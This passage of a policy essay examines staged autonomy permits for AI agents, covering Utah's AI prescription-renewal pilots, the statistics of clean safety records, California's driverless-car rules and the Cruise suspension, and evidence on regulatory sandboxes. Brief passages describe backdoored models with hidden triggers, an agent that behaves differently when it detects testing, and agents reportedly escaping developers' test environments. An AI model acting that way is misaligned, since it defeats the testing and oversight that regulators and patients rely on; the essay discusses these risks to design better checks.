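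The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Nolla's pilot was a month old in early November, had one year to run and could be renewed for two more. There were no reports that it had left its first stage.

Utah has also approved August AI, which would renew medicines for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would provide pelvic floor therapy through an app. Expect Fitness may screen symptoms, assess patients and offer gentle exercises to women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. It is unclear whether either has started treating patients. Legion Health also has an agreement to renew prescriptions. Cybernews reports that pilots are planned at two large hospital groups, University of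 Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

### How the stages fit the working scale

On the working scale, Doctronic's software is at Level 4 during the first stage if the physician counts as its user. It gathers the information and proposes a decision, which a physician approves or rejects. In the later stages it sends routine renewals by itself but still has to refer difficult cases, so it remains at Level 4. The only change is that it needs approval for the cases it must refer instead of for every renewal. Nolla's app follows the same pattern.

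Setting a separate level for routine prescriptions makes the change visible.

| Stage | What the physician does with a routine prescription | Level for routine prescriptions | Level for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Approves it before it goes out | 4 | 4 |
| Full retrospective review | Checks it afterwards | 5 | 4 |
| Sampling | Checks it only if it is in the sample | 5 | 4 |

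Neither way of rating the agent distinguishes the second stage from the third, although the number of prescriptions that physicians check falls by about 90%. For a patient, this drop could matter more than the change from Level 4 to Level 5. If a physician finds within a few days that a 90-day renewal was wrong, the patient can stop after a few tablets, but a patient whose renewal isn't in the sample may take the whole supply. Reviewing every prescription afterwards can prevent much of the harm that builds up slowly, but not a dangerous reaction to the first dose.

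The scale is also hard to apply here because the patient uses the agent but a clinician supervises it. The patient makes the request, but he can't judge whether the software has accounted for his kidney function correctly. His role is the same in all three stages, so a rating based on his involvement would miss the change in supervision. As with the shop's customer, the permission has to specify whose involvement counts, which here is the clinician's.

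A clinician's name on the prescription doesn't prove that a clinician took part. The Office says that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, but that the physician may approve it "through the protocol" rather than individually. In the later stages, the name identifies someone to contact rather than the person who made the decision. Doctronic's agreement also promises that the Division won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the clinician relied on the software and didn't deal with the patient directly. The Office's FAQ describes the named physician as accountable for the order. The patient can still sue, but that description is only partly true if the licensing authority has agreed not to act.

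Pharmacists provide a further check that the scale doesn't capture. A pharmacist handles each Doctronic renewal before the patient gets the drug and can refer it back to a physician, but is not asked to reassess the treatment.

The permitted task also stays narrow while supervision decreases. Even in the third stage, Doctronic's software couldn't change the dose of lisinopril, and Nolla's app couldn't prescribe a pill. A Level 5 rating for routine prescriptions therefore means much less than it would for an agent that could treat any illness. Both companies hope to widen the task. Pavelle wants to add drugs for diabetes and weight loss that Doctronic left out because patients inject them, and Fadul would like to treat acne in patients as young as 13. Neither change would alter the agent's level or stage, but each would involve patients and risks that the earlier reviews didn't cover. Under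 Doctronic's newer rule, the state could treat the added drugs as a separate group and have physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in advance.

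## How much evidence should precede more autonomy

At the end of each stage of a pilot, a regulator can raise the agent's autonomy limit, hold it or lower it. Raising it too early exposes people to errors that nobody will catch in time, while holding it too long wastes reviewers' time and delays the agent's benefits. A needless delay is usually easier to put right than an injury, so a regulator should demand good evidence before raising a limit but be willing to lower it on suspicion. Zheng and colleagues designed their scheme to let a company raise or lower a permission without reassessing what the agent can do. They expect most agents in real use to stay at the lowest three of their five levels, so holding a limit indefinitely can be a good result.

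### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles n cases and none of them leads to a serious event, such as a hospital admission. The true rate of serious events may still be above zero, because the agent may have been lucky. If each case independently has a probability p of ending badly, the chance of n clean cases in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

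p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no serious harm occurs in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm is about 3/n. That bound is 3% after 100 cases, 1.2% after 250 and 0.6% after 500. Utah's pilots were designed to change stage at roughly these points, so a first stage of 100 patients with no serious harm would still be compatible with software that seriously harms three patients in every 100. The true rate could also be far lower, and a trial that small can't distinguish between the two.

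While a person approves every decision, the regulator has to count the dangerous decisions the agent proposed, because the reviewer should have stopped them before they did any harm. An agent that has made serious errors needs a longer record to support the same claim than one that has made none.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
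| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

### Agreement with an expert

Pilots often measure how often an expert agrees with the agent, because the answer is available immediately. Suppose a physician agrees with 95 of an agent's first 100 decisions. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true agreement rates that fit this result:

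[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here a is the observed agreement rate of 0.95, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is 0.933 ± 0.045, or roughly 89% to 98%. Over the long run, the physician might therefore disagree with as few as one decision in 50 or as many as one in nine.

With a pass mark of 95 out of 100 cases, an agent with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing, while an agent with a true rate of 95% has a 38% chance of failing. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 95%. An agent with an observed rate of 97% would need about 460 cases to meet it.

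Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because a physician who sees only what the software gathered, as in Doctronic's pilot, may make the same mistakes. Some disagreements are harmless, such as whether to supply a drug for 60 days or 90, but an agreement rate counts them the same as a missed drug interaction that could kill someone. A regulator should therefore grade disagreements by severity and find out what happened to the patients, for instance by contacting them when their supply runs out and checking hospital records.

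### How much evidence a task needs

An agent needs to handle about 30,000 cases without a serious event to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The online shop from earlier sections, with 10,000 refunds a month, would reach that number in three months. A clinic that renewed 100 prescriptions a week would need nearly six years. If a physician spent two minutes reviewing each renewal, the reviews would take 1,000 hours in total.

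Low-severity tasks can proceed on less evidence, because the regulator cares about the error rate multiplied by the harm each error does. After 500 clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%. If an agent's worst possible error costs a shop $100, the average loss is at most about 60 cents per refund. When the worst possible error is a patient's death, the same record is compatible with up to six deaths per 1,000 patients, which nobody would accept.

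Severity depends on the worst error that the agent's tools allow, however mild its usual mistakes are. A refund agent's work is low-severity if the bank rejects any payment above $100, but high-severity if the agent can empty the account, even though most refunds are small. The number of people affected matters too, because a 0.6% rate of unpleasant rashes would mean 600 rashes among 100,000 patients.

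A regulator can also limit how many cases the next stage includes. After n clean cases, a further m cases should produce at most about 3m/n serious events on average, if the upper bound holds. In both Utah pilots, the planned second stage has four times as many patients as the first, so the bound allows about 12 serious events in the second stage after a clean first one. If the regulator will accept no more than three, each new stage can only be as large as the whole clean record so far. The total would then double with each stage, from 100 to 200 to 400, and pass 30,000 during the ninth new stage. This way, evidence can accumulate while fewer people depend on the agent. However, the harm must be slow enough to detect between stages, and somebody has to look for it.

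### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble past ones. Pilots usually violate both assumptions to some degree. If 250 prescriptions went to 100 patients and the software's errors depend mainly on the patient, the trial has closer to 100 independent cases than 250, so the upper bound is closer to 3% than 1.2%.

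The people who join a pilot may also differ from later patients. Someone who volunteers to get a prescription from an app is probably comfortable with technology, and may be younger and healthier. Suppose only 10 of 500 patients in a trial have kidney disease. Even if all 10 do well, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes in that group is 26%. A regulator could require a minimum number of cases from each high-risk group, or exclude those groups until the evidence exists.

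Developers often update their models during a pilot. If the first 400 of 500 clean cases used an old model, only 100 of them are direct evidence about the new one, and the upper bound goes back up to 3%. The older cases are still useful if the change was small, but somebody has to justify that judgement.

Reviewers who know that officials are studying them may read each case more carefully than they will a year later, so the pilot would overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary use. They may also be reluctant to contradict software that is usually right, which would raise the agreement rate without improving the decisions. The regulator could measure the effect of this reluctance by having some physicians decide the same cases without seeing the software's recommendation.

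An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Singh and colleagues describe robot-control models with a deliberately planted hidden trigger. Such a model can perform well on ordinary tasks and depart from its instructions only when the trigger appears. An agent that recognised signs of a test could produce the same pattern without an attacker. Testers might then learn nothing from 30,000 clean cases about how the agent behaves when nobody is checking, because the sample would contain none of the relevant cases. They can reduce this risk by making reviewed cases look identical to unreviewed ones, and by waiting until the agent has acted before choosing at random which cases to review.

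Finally, the regulator learns less once prior review ends. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Physicians who check every case and recognise the errors will find about 30 instead of the usual 10, a clear increase. Physicians who check a random 10% will find about three instead of one, but even if the agent hasn't changed, they will find three or more in about 8% of months. The regulator also stops learning what a physician would have decided without the software. It could preserve some of this information by keeping a small random share of cases under prior review.

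### California's permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has faced the same decision about self-driving cars for more than a decade. Companies have been able to test the cars with a driver behind the wheel since September 2014. The DMV could issue permits for driverless testing and for public use from April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

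California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. An ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and a heavy truck 500,000. The testing rules in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* require companies to cover all the roads and conditions in the system's operational design domain. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but a company can't charge them fares until it has a deployment permit.

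California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that officials based the 50,000-mile figure on testing data from companies that had already received driverless permits. They didn't derive it from an acceptable crash rate. They promise to judge each application as a whole instead of relying on mileage alone, which is sensible because 100,000 miles without a serious crash would exclude only rates above three per 100,000 miles. To exclude a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death.

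Most of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Each company must submit a safety case and report hard braking, cars that get stuck in traffic, and system failures that forced a test driver to take over. These events are common enough to measure in a modest number of miles. The equivalents for a refund agent might be rejected payments, corrected sums and cases it abandoned. But a regulator who relies on such events assumes that they are correlated with serious harm, which may not be true, since a car may brake hard to avoid hitting a child.

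The DMV also has no numerical pass mark for safety. A company must satisfy officials that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) by the law firm Covington. This lets the DMV consider evidence that a formula would leave out, but makes its decisions harder to predict and challenge. Covington also reports that a truckers' union had promised to sue over the rules, so they may change again.

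### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the deployment stage when one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), another vehicle hit the pedestrian, who fell into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

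Pulling over is normally a safe response to a problem, but here it increased the risk of further injury. Reports of hard braking would have drawn attention to the wrong part of the incident, because the car braked appropriately and the danger came from its slow movement afterwards. Few test miles are likely to include a pedestrian trapped under the car, so a tester would have to stage that situation with a dummy or simulate it.

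According to the order, Cruise met DMV officials the day after the crash and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, but didn't tell them it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It gave the omission as a separate ground for suspending the testing permit, because it couldn't assess the cars properly without that information.

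Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, CBS News reported in *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, so it could go back to an earlier stage instead of stopping all its work. The DMV set no length for the suspension in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, which is a better condition for return than a date because a fault may still be there when a fixed suspension ends.

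The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August 2023, when it halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars after one of them hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). A smaller fleet has fewer crashes, but each remaining car is as likely as before to make the same mistake. San Francisco had wanted more caution from the start and had asked the state's utilities commission, which shares authority over these cars, to require proof of safety before expansion and to allow expansion in small steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

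The 2026 rules let the DMV impose partial restrictions, such as reducing a fleet, confining it to certain areas or hours, or requiring a driver in the car again. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. A driverless testing permit is valid only while the company holds a permit for testing with a driver, so the earlier stage remains available.

The rules only partly address the problem of missing evidence. Companies must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the video that Cruise left out showed what happened afterwards. The DMV can ask for more evidence, but only if it knows that evidence exists. Police officers now provide some independent information, because since July 2026 they have been able to issue notices when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law.

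The wording on reinstatement is also weaker than that of the 2023 order. A company whose testing permit the DMV has suspended must stop testing until it "has described" how it addressed the problem, which, read literally, requires only a description. The DMV should require proof, as it did with Cruise.

### Setting the rule in advance

The regulator should write the conditions for raising and lowering a limit before the trial begins. Otherwise a company can keep testing until it gets a good result. An agent with a true agreement rate of 90% has a 6% chance of scoring at least 95 in 100, but if the company can run ten separate tests and submit the best one, the chance rises to 45%. The regulator should therefore fix the number of cases and require the company to report every attempt.

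Suppose the shop's clerks must approve every refund, and the shop wants its agent to pay refunds of up to $200 without their approval. The permission might include these terms.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit | An outside checker finds at most 12 wrong refunds in a random 1,000, and none of the agent's payments lacked a required approval |
| Wait at least | Three months, plus time for complaints about the last refunds to arrive |
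| Hold the limit | The agent misses the pass mark, or the records are incomplete |
| Lower the limit at once | The agent makes a payment without a required approval, or the shop withholds records |
| Lower the limit after a monthly check | The checker finds at least four wrong refunds in a random 100 |
| Collect new evidence | The shop changes the model, adds a tool or starts selling a different kind of product |

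The pass mark of 12 errors in 1,000 rules out an error rate of 2%. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time. The checker should use bank records and customers' complaints as well as the shop's own log, because the Cruise case showed how much a regulator can miss when it depends on the company's account.

A minimum duration matters because a busy agent can complete 1,000 cases in a few days, possibly before it faces a Christmas rush or fraudsters discover its weaknesses. A mileage minimum has the same drawback, since a hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in five days, perhaps without driving in rain. In medicine, the minimum duration should be long enough for side effects to appear, so a trial of 90-day prescriptions should last well over 90 days.

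The monthly trigger has to balance false alarms against missed problems. If the agent's error rate stays at 1%, a random sample of 100 refunds will include four or more wrong ones in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four and a half years. If the rate rises to 5%, the check has about a 74% chance of detecting the rise in any given month. Lowering the trigger from four to three would detect more problems but cause a false alarm about once a year. With either trigger, the permission should require the shop to keep enough trained clerks to take over from the agent.

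Deciding how much evidence to demand after a change is harder. California lists seven changes that require a company to modify its driverless testing permit, including new areas, different hours and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. Before it applies, the company must have driven 25,000 miles with a test driver, half the original minimum, because the DMV assumes the new application builds on the first. For changes to a deployed service, the *Order to Adopt* for deployment also requires 25,000 test miles, with or without a driver, and an updated safety case that may use simulations.

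The DMV records the version of the driving software on the application form, but a new version isn't among the seven changes. For an AI agent's permission, a new model should count as a material change, as it would under Feng and colleagues' certificates, but requiring a complete restart every time would discourage developers from fixing faults, including security faults. The shop could instead run the new model on several thousand stored requests without letting it pay anyone, and have clerks examine every case where its decision differs from the old model's. Stored requests can't show how customers would answer the new model's questions, and the comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make. The shop would therefore need a shorter period of prior review with new customers before it restored the old limit.

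## The case for and against permitting autonomy by stages

Rules about evidence matter only if a regulator should be running staged trials in the first place. The case for running them has four premises:

- Some rules keep useful agents out for reasons that no longer apply.
- Sandboxes help new products reach the market.
- Supervised use teaches regulators things they couldn't learn otherwise.
- Limits on the agent keep the harm from early mistakes small.

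Supporters want to permit AI agents because existing rules are outdated and innovation is slow. They prefer to do this gradually, instead of repealing the rules, so that regulators can learn and harm stays limited. They need both arguments, because if the regulator learns nothing from a sandbox, it has only exempted one company from the rules.

### Rules that keep agents out

Many agents don't need a sandbox. An online shop can usually let an agent issue refunds unsupervised without asking a regulator, so it can run its own staged trial, and it would bear most of the losses itself. A sandbox matters where the law reserves work for a licensed person, as with prescriptions, or requires a person to oversee the work.

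Some of the reasons for a law can stop applying as technology improves. When legislators first required a licensed prescriber, only a trained person could check a new medicine against the ones a patient already took. Software can now do that in a second. Nabil, who directs technology policy at a Washington think tank, argues that regulators can use what they observe in a sandbox to adjust such rules or repeal the cumbersome ones.

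Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, makes the fullest case against suspending rules in a sandbox. A law professor who studies financial technology, she points out that these rules exist to protect the public. In her view, many financial start-ups have profited less from better technology than from avoiding consumer-protection rules that bind their competitors. She also doubts that a regulator can replace a suspended rule with equally good conditions, because the company helps to write those conditions and may not understand the harm it could cause, and officials who lack technical knowledge will hesitate to overrule it.

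The prescriber requirement also gives the licensing board a person to discipline and the patient an occasion to see a doctor. A regulator who wants to suspend such a rule should list every function it serves and say what will replace each one. Allen's objection is a good reason to have physicians write that list, since they know the rule's purpose better than the company or a general AI office does.

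Allen also cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who think the case for loosening rules is strongest in closed fields where little innovation happens. Allen concludes that AI isn't such a field, because it already attracts enormous investment. But the relevant field is the one where the agent would work. Medicine and law restrict who may do the work and change slowly, however much money flows into AI. Ford and Ashkenazy's argument therefore supports sandboxes for particular licensed tasks much better than it supports general relief for AI companies.

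### Whether sandboxes help innovation

The best evidence comes from the British financial sandbox, and the two main studies of it disagree about whether participants gain anything.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), tracks the capital that British financial start-ups raised between 2014 and mid-2019. By then the FCA had admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five cohorts. It had picked firms with a genuine innovation and a well-developed testing plan, which would probably have attracted investors anyway. To account for this, the economists compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms the FCA accepted later, since both groups had passed the same selection.

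Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 each, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The economists got almost the same figure for capital when they compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and patented substantially more.

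In the working paper, the gain was largest in the first two quarters after entry and too small to detect after four quarters. Cornelli and colleagues infer from this timing that entry certifies a firm's quality to investors who can't judge it themselves. They also found that firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, so the regulator's advice probably helps too.

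Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and found no benefit to the participants. They matched each sandbox company with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. Sandbox companies were bigger, averaging 22 employees to the start-ups' 11, and raised money more often. But they had been ahead before they entered, and the gap didn't grow measurably afterwards, so the difference seems to come from which companies the FCA selected.

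| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox companies | Five cohorts, 2016–2019 | 46 for size and 38 for fundraising, from the same cohorts |
| Comparison | Later entrants, and similar firms that never entered | One similar start-up each, and the same companies before entry |
| Change after entry | 15% more capital and a 50% higher chance of raising any | No detectable change |
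| Other companies in the industry | No estimate | More new start-ups and more fundraising within a year |
| Effect on customers | No estimate | No estimate |

The second study's small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The sandbox companies in that study raised capital in about 20% of quarters before entry. The estimated change after entry is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range of about −8 to +6 points based on the standard error implied by the published results. A 50% rise from 20% would be 10 points, which is outside that range. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how the two statistical models treat a company's characteristics.

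They did find a benefit to other companies. More start-ups appeared in an industry in the second and third quarters after one of its companies entered the sandbox, and more of them raised money in the fourth. One explanation is imitation. The first regulated British equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy shares in small companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same method.

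This is the most encouraging result for supporters, because it suggests that a sandbox can open a market instead of just favouring its participants. It is also fragile, because the study highlights three positive results from 18 tests, which covered two outcomes in each of nine quarters, from four before entry to four after. On average, nearly two of those tests would pass the study's loosest statistical threshold by chance.

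If the imitation effect isn't real, a sandbox may only redirect investment towards the companies it admits. Knight and Mitchell (2020), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, observe that most of the debate is about sandbox firms' customers and overlooks the firms' competitors, who must still follow the rules that the regulator suspended for those firms. A Utah company that employs physicians to renew prescriptions is in that position. Regulators could reduce the unfairness by publishing the conditions of each pilot and offering the same terms to anyone who meets them.

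Neither study measured whether customers were better off. Start-ups that struggled to raise money are also a poor guide to AI, which has plenty of investors. Allen goes further and doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify loosening any rules. Much of her evidence comes from 2024, including a study in which specialised legal research tools gave wrong information at least 17% of the time. That part of her argument is outdated, since agents now finish many research tasks that take a skilled person several hours. She is still right that a product can succeed without benefiting the public, so a medical pilot has to measure patients' health as well as the company's growth.

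### Capacity and attractiveness in the EU

Even a well-designed sandbox does nothing for innovation if regulators can't run it or companies don't apply, and Ahern sees both dangers in the EU. The AI Act covers everything from physical safety to fundamental rights, so a national authority needs expertise in many fields. It also has to assist companies, explain the law to them, supervise them and enforce the law. In 2024 she counted financial sandboxes in 19 of the 27 member states. She suggests that some of the others may have none because they lack technical expertise, staff and money, and AI sandboxes will need more of each.

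Experience in finance supports her concern. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, based on interviews with regulators who had set up sandboxes. Almost two thirds of them had significantly underestimated the resources required. Sandboxes need these resources because regulators give each company individual attention, which is also what companies value most, so a regulator can't cut back much without making the sandbox less useful.

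Companies may also avoid sandboxes because they have to reveal their products' weaknesses to an authority that may later enforce the law against them. Ahern lists confidentiality among their likely concerns. They get advice in return, but as she reads the AI Act, they get no relief from its requirements and no presumption that they comply. They could instead follow the EU's technical standards and go straight to a conformity assessment.

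American states have offered more relief but still struggled to attract companies. Arizona's financial sandbox had one participant when Allen wrote her article, and 13 former participants from the previous five years. Low demand isn't always a failure, since companies may have found that the ordinary rules weren't much of an obstacle, but in that case the sandbox wasn't needed. Many American programmes have also found it hard to turn their findings into wider reform, as Nabil, who supports sandboxes, accepts.

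### What regulators learn

Some facts about an agent emerge only in supervised use. A laboratory test can measure how often software picks the right drug, but not how many of its wrong choices a busy physician catches or whether patients answer its questions honestly. Regulators need this information to judge how much review is enough. Nabil expects close contact with companies to give regulators timely evidence of how rules affect businesses and consumers, so they can refine the rules step by step.

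Allen thinks that what regulators learn from sandboxes will be skewed. Companies volunteer for a sandbox and regulators choose among them, often without clear criteria. Regulators learn nothing about companies that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about companies that claim the law doesn't apply to them. A company that expects its agent to do badly will probably not apply, so regulators could easily overestimate how well such agents work in general.

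The regulator also gets most of its information from the company. In Doctronic's pilot, for example, the company's own physicians produced the agreement rates that the state first published. Allen describes cognitive capture, in which officials who hear mainly from an industry can adopt its view of the world without any bribery or bad faith. This is more likely when the technology is complex and the officials can't check what they are told. A sandbox makes it worse, because the regulator has chosen the company and wants its choice to succeed.

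Checking such data takes staff. If a specialist needs three days a month to go through one pilot's records and interview a few of its reviewers, ten pilots take 30 working days a month, which is more than one person has. A regulator with a single specialist would have to skip some checks or admit fewer companies. Admitting fewer is better, because an unchecked pilot exposes the public to the risks of an experiment without producing the knowledge that an experiment should.

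Canada provides a discouraging precedent. Its provincial regulators used sandbox exemptions to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to Allen's account of research by the legal scholar Douglas Sarro, the regulators seldom anticipated new risks. They tended to act when a risk resembled a familiar one from the securities business, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. The evidence comes from one unusually troublesome industry in one country, but close supervision was supposed to prevent these failures.

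Sarro (2025) suggests that regulators keep sandboxes but use them to test new ways of achieving ordinary regulatory goals, such as consumer protection, instead of promoting innovation for its own sake. Staged autonomy suits this approach well. A prescription pilot could test which form of review protects patients best, and a finding that physicians must keep approving every blood thinner prescription would then count as a success.

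A regulator can also learn much without suspending any rule. According to the 2019 report that Allen cites, regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial, often through an innovation office that answers companies' questions. A clinic could test an agent by running it silently alongside physicians and comparing their decisions, with no patient depending on the software. A silent trial can't show how patients or reviewers behave once the software is in charge, but it could replace much of the first stage of a pilot and would eliminate weak products before a regulator granted them an exemption.

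### Whether early harm stays small

Stages limit how many people depend on an agent while its faults are still unknown. If software makes dangerous errors in 2% of cases, a first stage of 100 patients exposes about two people to them, while a statewide launch for 100,000 patients exposes about 2,000. If physicians review the decisions, fewer errors reach patients. Limiting exposure in this way is the best argument for staged permission when harms occur one case at a time.

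Permitting autonomy by stages fails to limit harm when a single error can affect many people. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the first stage covers 100 refunds of at most $200 each, so the shop can lose no more than $20,000 in refunds. But the agent also reads the customer mailbox, which may contain the addresses of 50,000 people, and it could leak all of them while handling its first case. The stage limits the number of refunds but not what the agent can access. A regulator therefore has to restrict that access as well, for instance by giving the agent only the emails for its 100 cases.

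Sandbox experiments can also harm people who never agreed to take part. A patient who signs up for an app has at least agreed to use it, unlike a job candidate rejected by an employer's software or the pedestrian trapped under the Cruise car. Allen adds that regulators and companies often settle the terms of a sandbox between themselves, so the people affected may have no way to learn the terms, let alone object to them.

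Supporters can answer that human work also puts outsiders at risk, and that a small supervised trial exposes fewer people than an unsupervised launch would. This answer is good if the alternative is an unsupervised launch, but weaker if a licensed person would otherwise keep doing the work. A fair policy would start with tasks whose harm falls mainly on willing participants, and would require notice to outsiders and insurance that pays them when a task does affect them.

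### Pressure to raise the limit

Even if a regulator satisfies all four premises on the first day, the scheme could still go wrong over time. Companies always have a reason to ask for more autonomy, and hardly any will ask for their limit to be lowered. Allen observes that human checks cancel many of the savings that AI is supposed to bring, so a company profits most once the reviewers have gone.

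When the Canadian platforms' time in the sandbox ran out, they still couldn't comply with securities law. The regulators made their exemptions permanent rather than enforce the law and effectively close the platforms. By then, closure would have hurt the platforms' employees and customers. Something similar could happen with a prescription service that has 50,000 patients, especially if the physicians who used to do the work had found other jobs.

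Regulators do sometimes lower the limits on autonomy, but they acted late with Cruise, which kept its driverless permits until one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. Conditions written in advance, such as Nolla's automatic return to prior review, make it easier to lower limits sooner. A final date would also help if the old rule came back into force unless the regulator published reasons for changing it.

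### Competition between regulators

Governments use sandboxes to attract business. Allen cites Ross Buckley and other legal scholars, who describe a sandbox as a signal that a place is "open for business". Companies can respond by choosing the most lenient regulator, which is the arbitrage Ahern fears in the EU. Delaware's interest in company fees gives it a similar incentive to attract business. States could compete directly on autonomy levels. If one state allowed Level 4 after 250 cases, another could offer it after 100.

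Common standards would prevent this, but governments have little reason to agree on them. As Allen points out, a government can't advertise its rules as friendlier if every other government has the same ones. Joint trials have also gone badly. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited applications for cross-border tests, and applicants had to satisfy the criteria of every country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network hasn't run a second round.

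But there is also some pressure toward stricter trials. If investors treat admission to a sandbox as a certificate of quality, as Cornelli and colleagues believe, admission by a careless regulator should be worth less. A hospital choosing between two prescription agents might likewise prefer the one that passed the stricter trial. This works only when buyers know how the trials differ, and most patients who download an app won't know.

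### Mistaking a level for a safety rating

People may also mistake an autonomy level for a certificate of quality. Hellmann and colleagues quote a Deloitte report in which companies said that acceptance into the FCA's sandbox had made them more credible to investors and customers. A numbered level would be even easier to advertise. "Approved for Level 5" sounds like a top grade, although it means only that nobody has to take part in the agent's decisions. Other people may assume that a Level 2 agent must be safe, whatever tools it has.

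Delaware's draft bill partly addresses this by requiring a company to disclose that the state doesn't endorse it. A regulator could also forbid companies to advertise the level by itself. A longer notice would be much harder to misread than a number. For example, a company could state that its software may renew 190 listed medicines, that a physician checks one renewal in ten afterwards, and how many errors the software made in its last 1,000 cases.

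### Risks inside the developer's own tests

A regulatory sandbox for deployed products starts when a company has a product to offer the public. By then, the developer may have run the agent for months in its own test environments. Limits on finished products would not have prevented the escapes from such environments that developers reported in 2026.

The EU's sandboxes can start somewhat earlier, because the AI Act lets them cover a system's development and training as well as its testing before sale. But they are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't apply isn't supervised through them. Preventing these incidents requires duties that apply to every developer of powerful agents, such as keeping test environments secure and promptly reporting any escape. Staged permission can't replace those duties, but leaving them to other rules doesn't make it weaker, as long as nobody claims that it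 covers the whole risk.

### The proposed federal sandbox in the United States

The largest current proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced on 10 September 2025. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reports that the 41-page bill would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy run a sandbox through which AI developers could apply for waivers or modifications of federal regulations.

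Under the SANDBOX Act, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, a waiver would last up to two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten. Applicants would have to explain how their project benefits consumers or the economy, describe foreseeable risks such as fraud, and say how they would reduce them. Participants would publicly disclose that they were in the sandbox and notify regulators of any harm within 72 hours. The programme would end 12 years after it began, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*, which also mentions deadlines as short as 90 days.

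Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that developers need room to experiment without "outdated or inflexible federal rules", as the committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* puts it. The committee has also published endorsements from academics, policy experts and the technology industry. The R Street Institute, a think tank, supports the SANDBOX Act as a pro-innovation measure in *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. Cruz replied to those who fear a general exemption that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

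*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) places the bill in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. Allen's general objections apply especially strongly to the bill. Ten years is about as long as regulatory sandboxes have existed, and a company that had operated under a waiver for that long would be very hard to bring back under the ordinary rule. The Canadian regulators found this difficult after a much more modest experiment.

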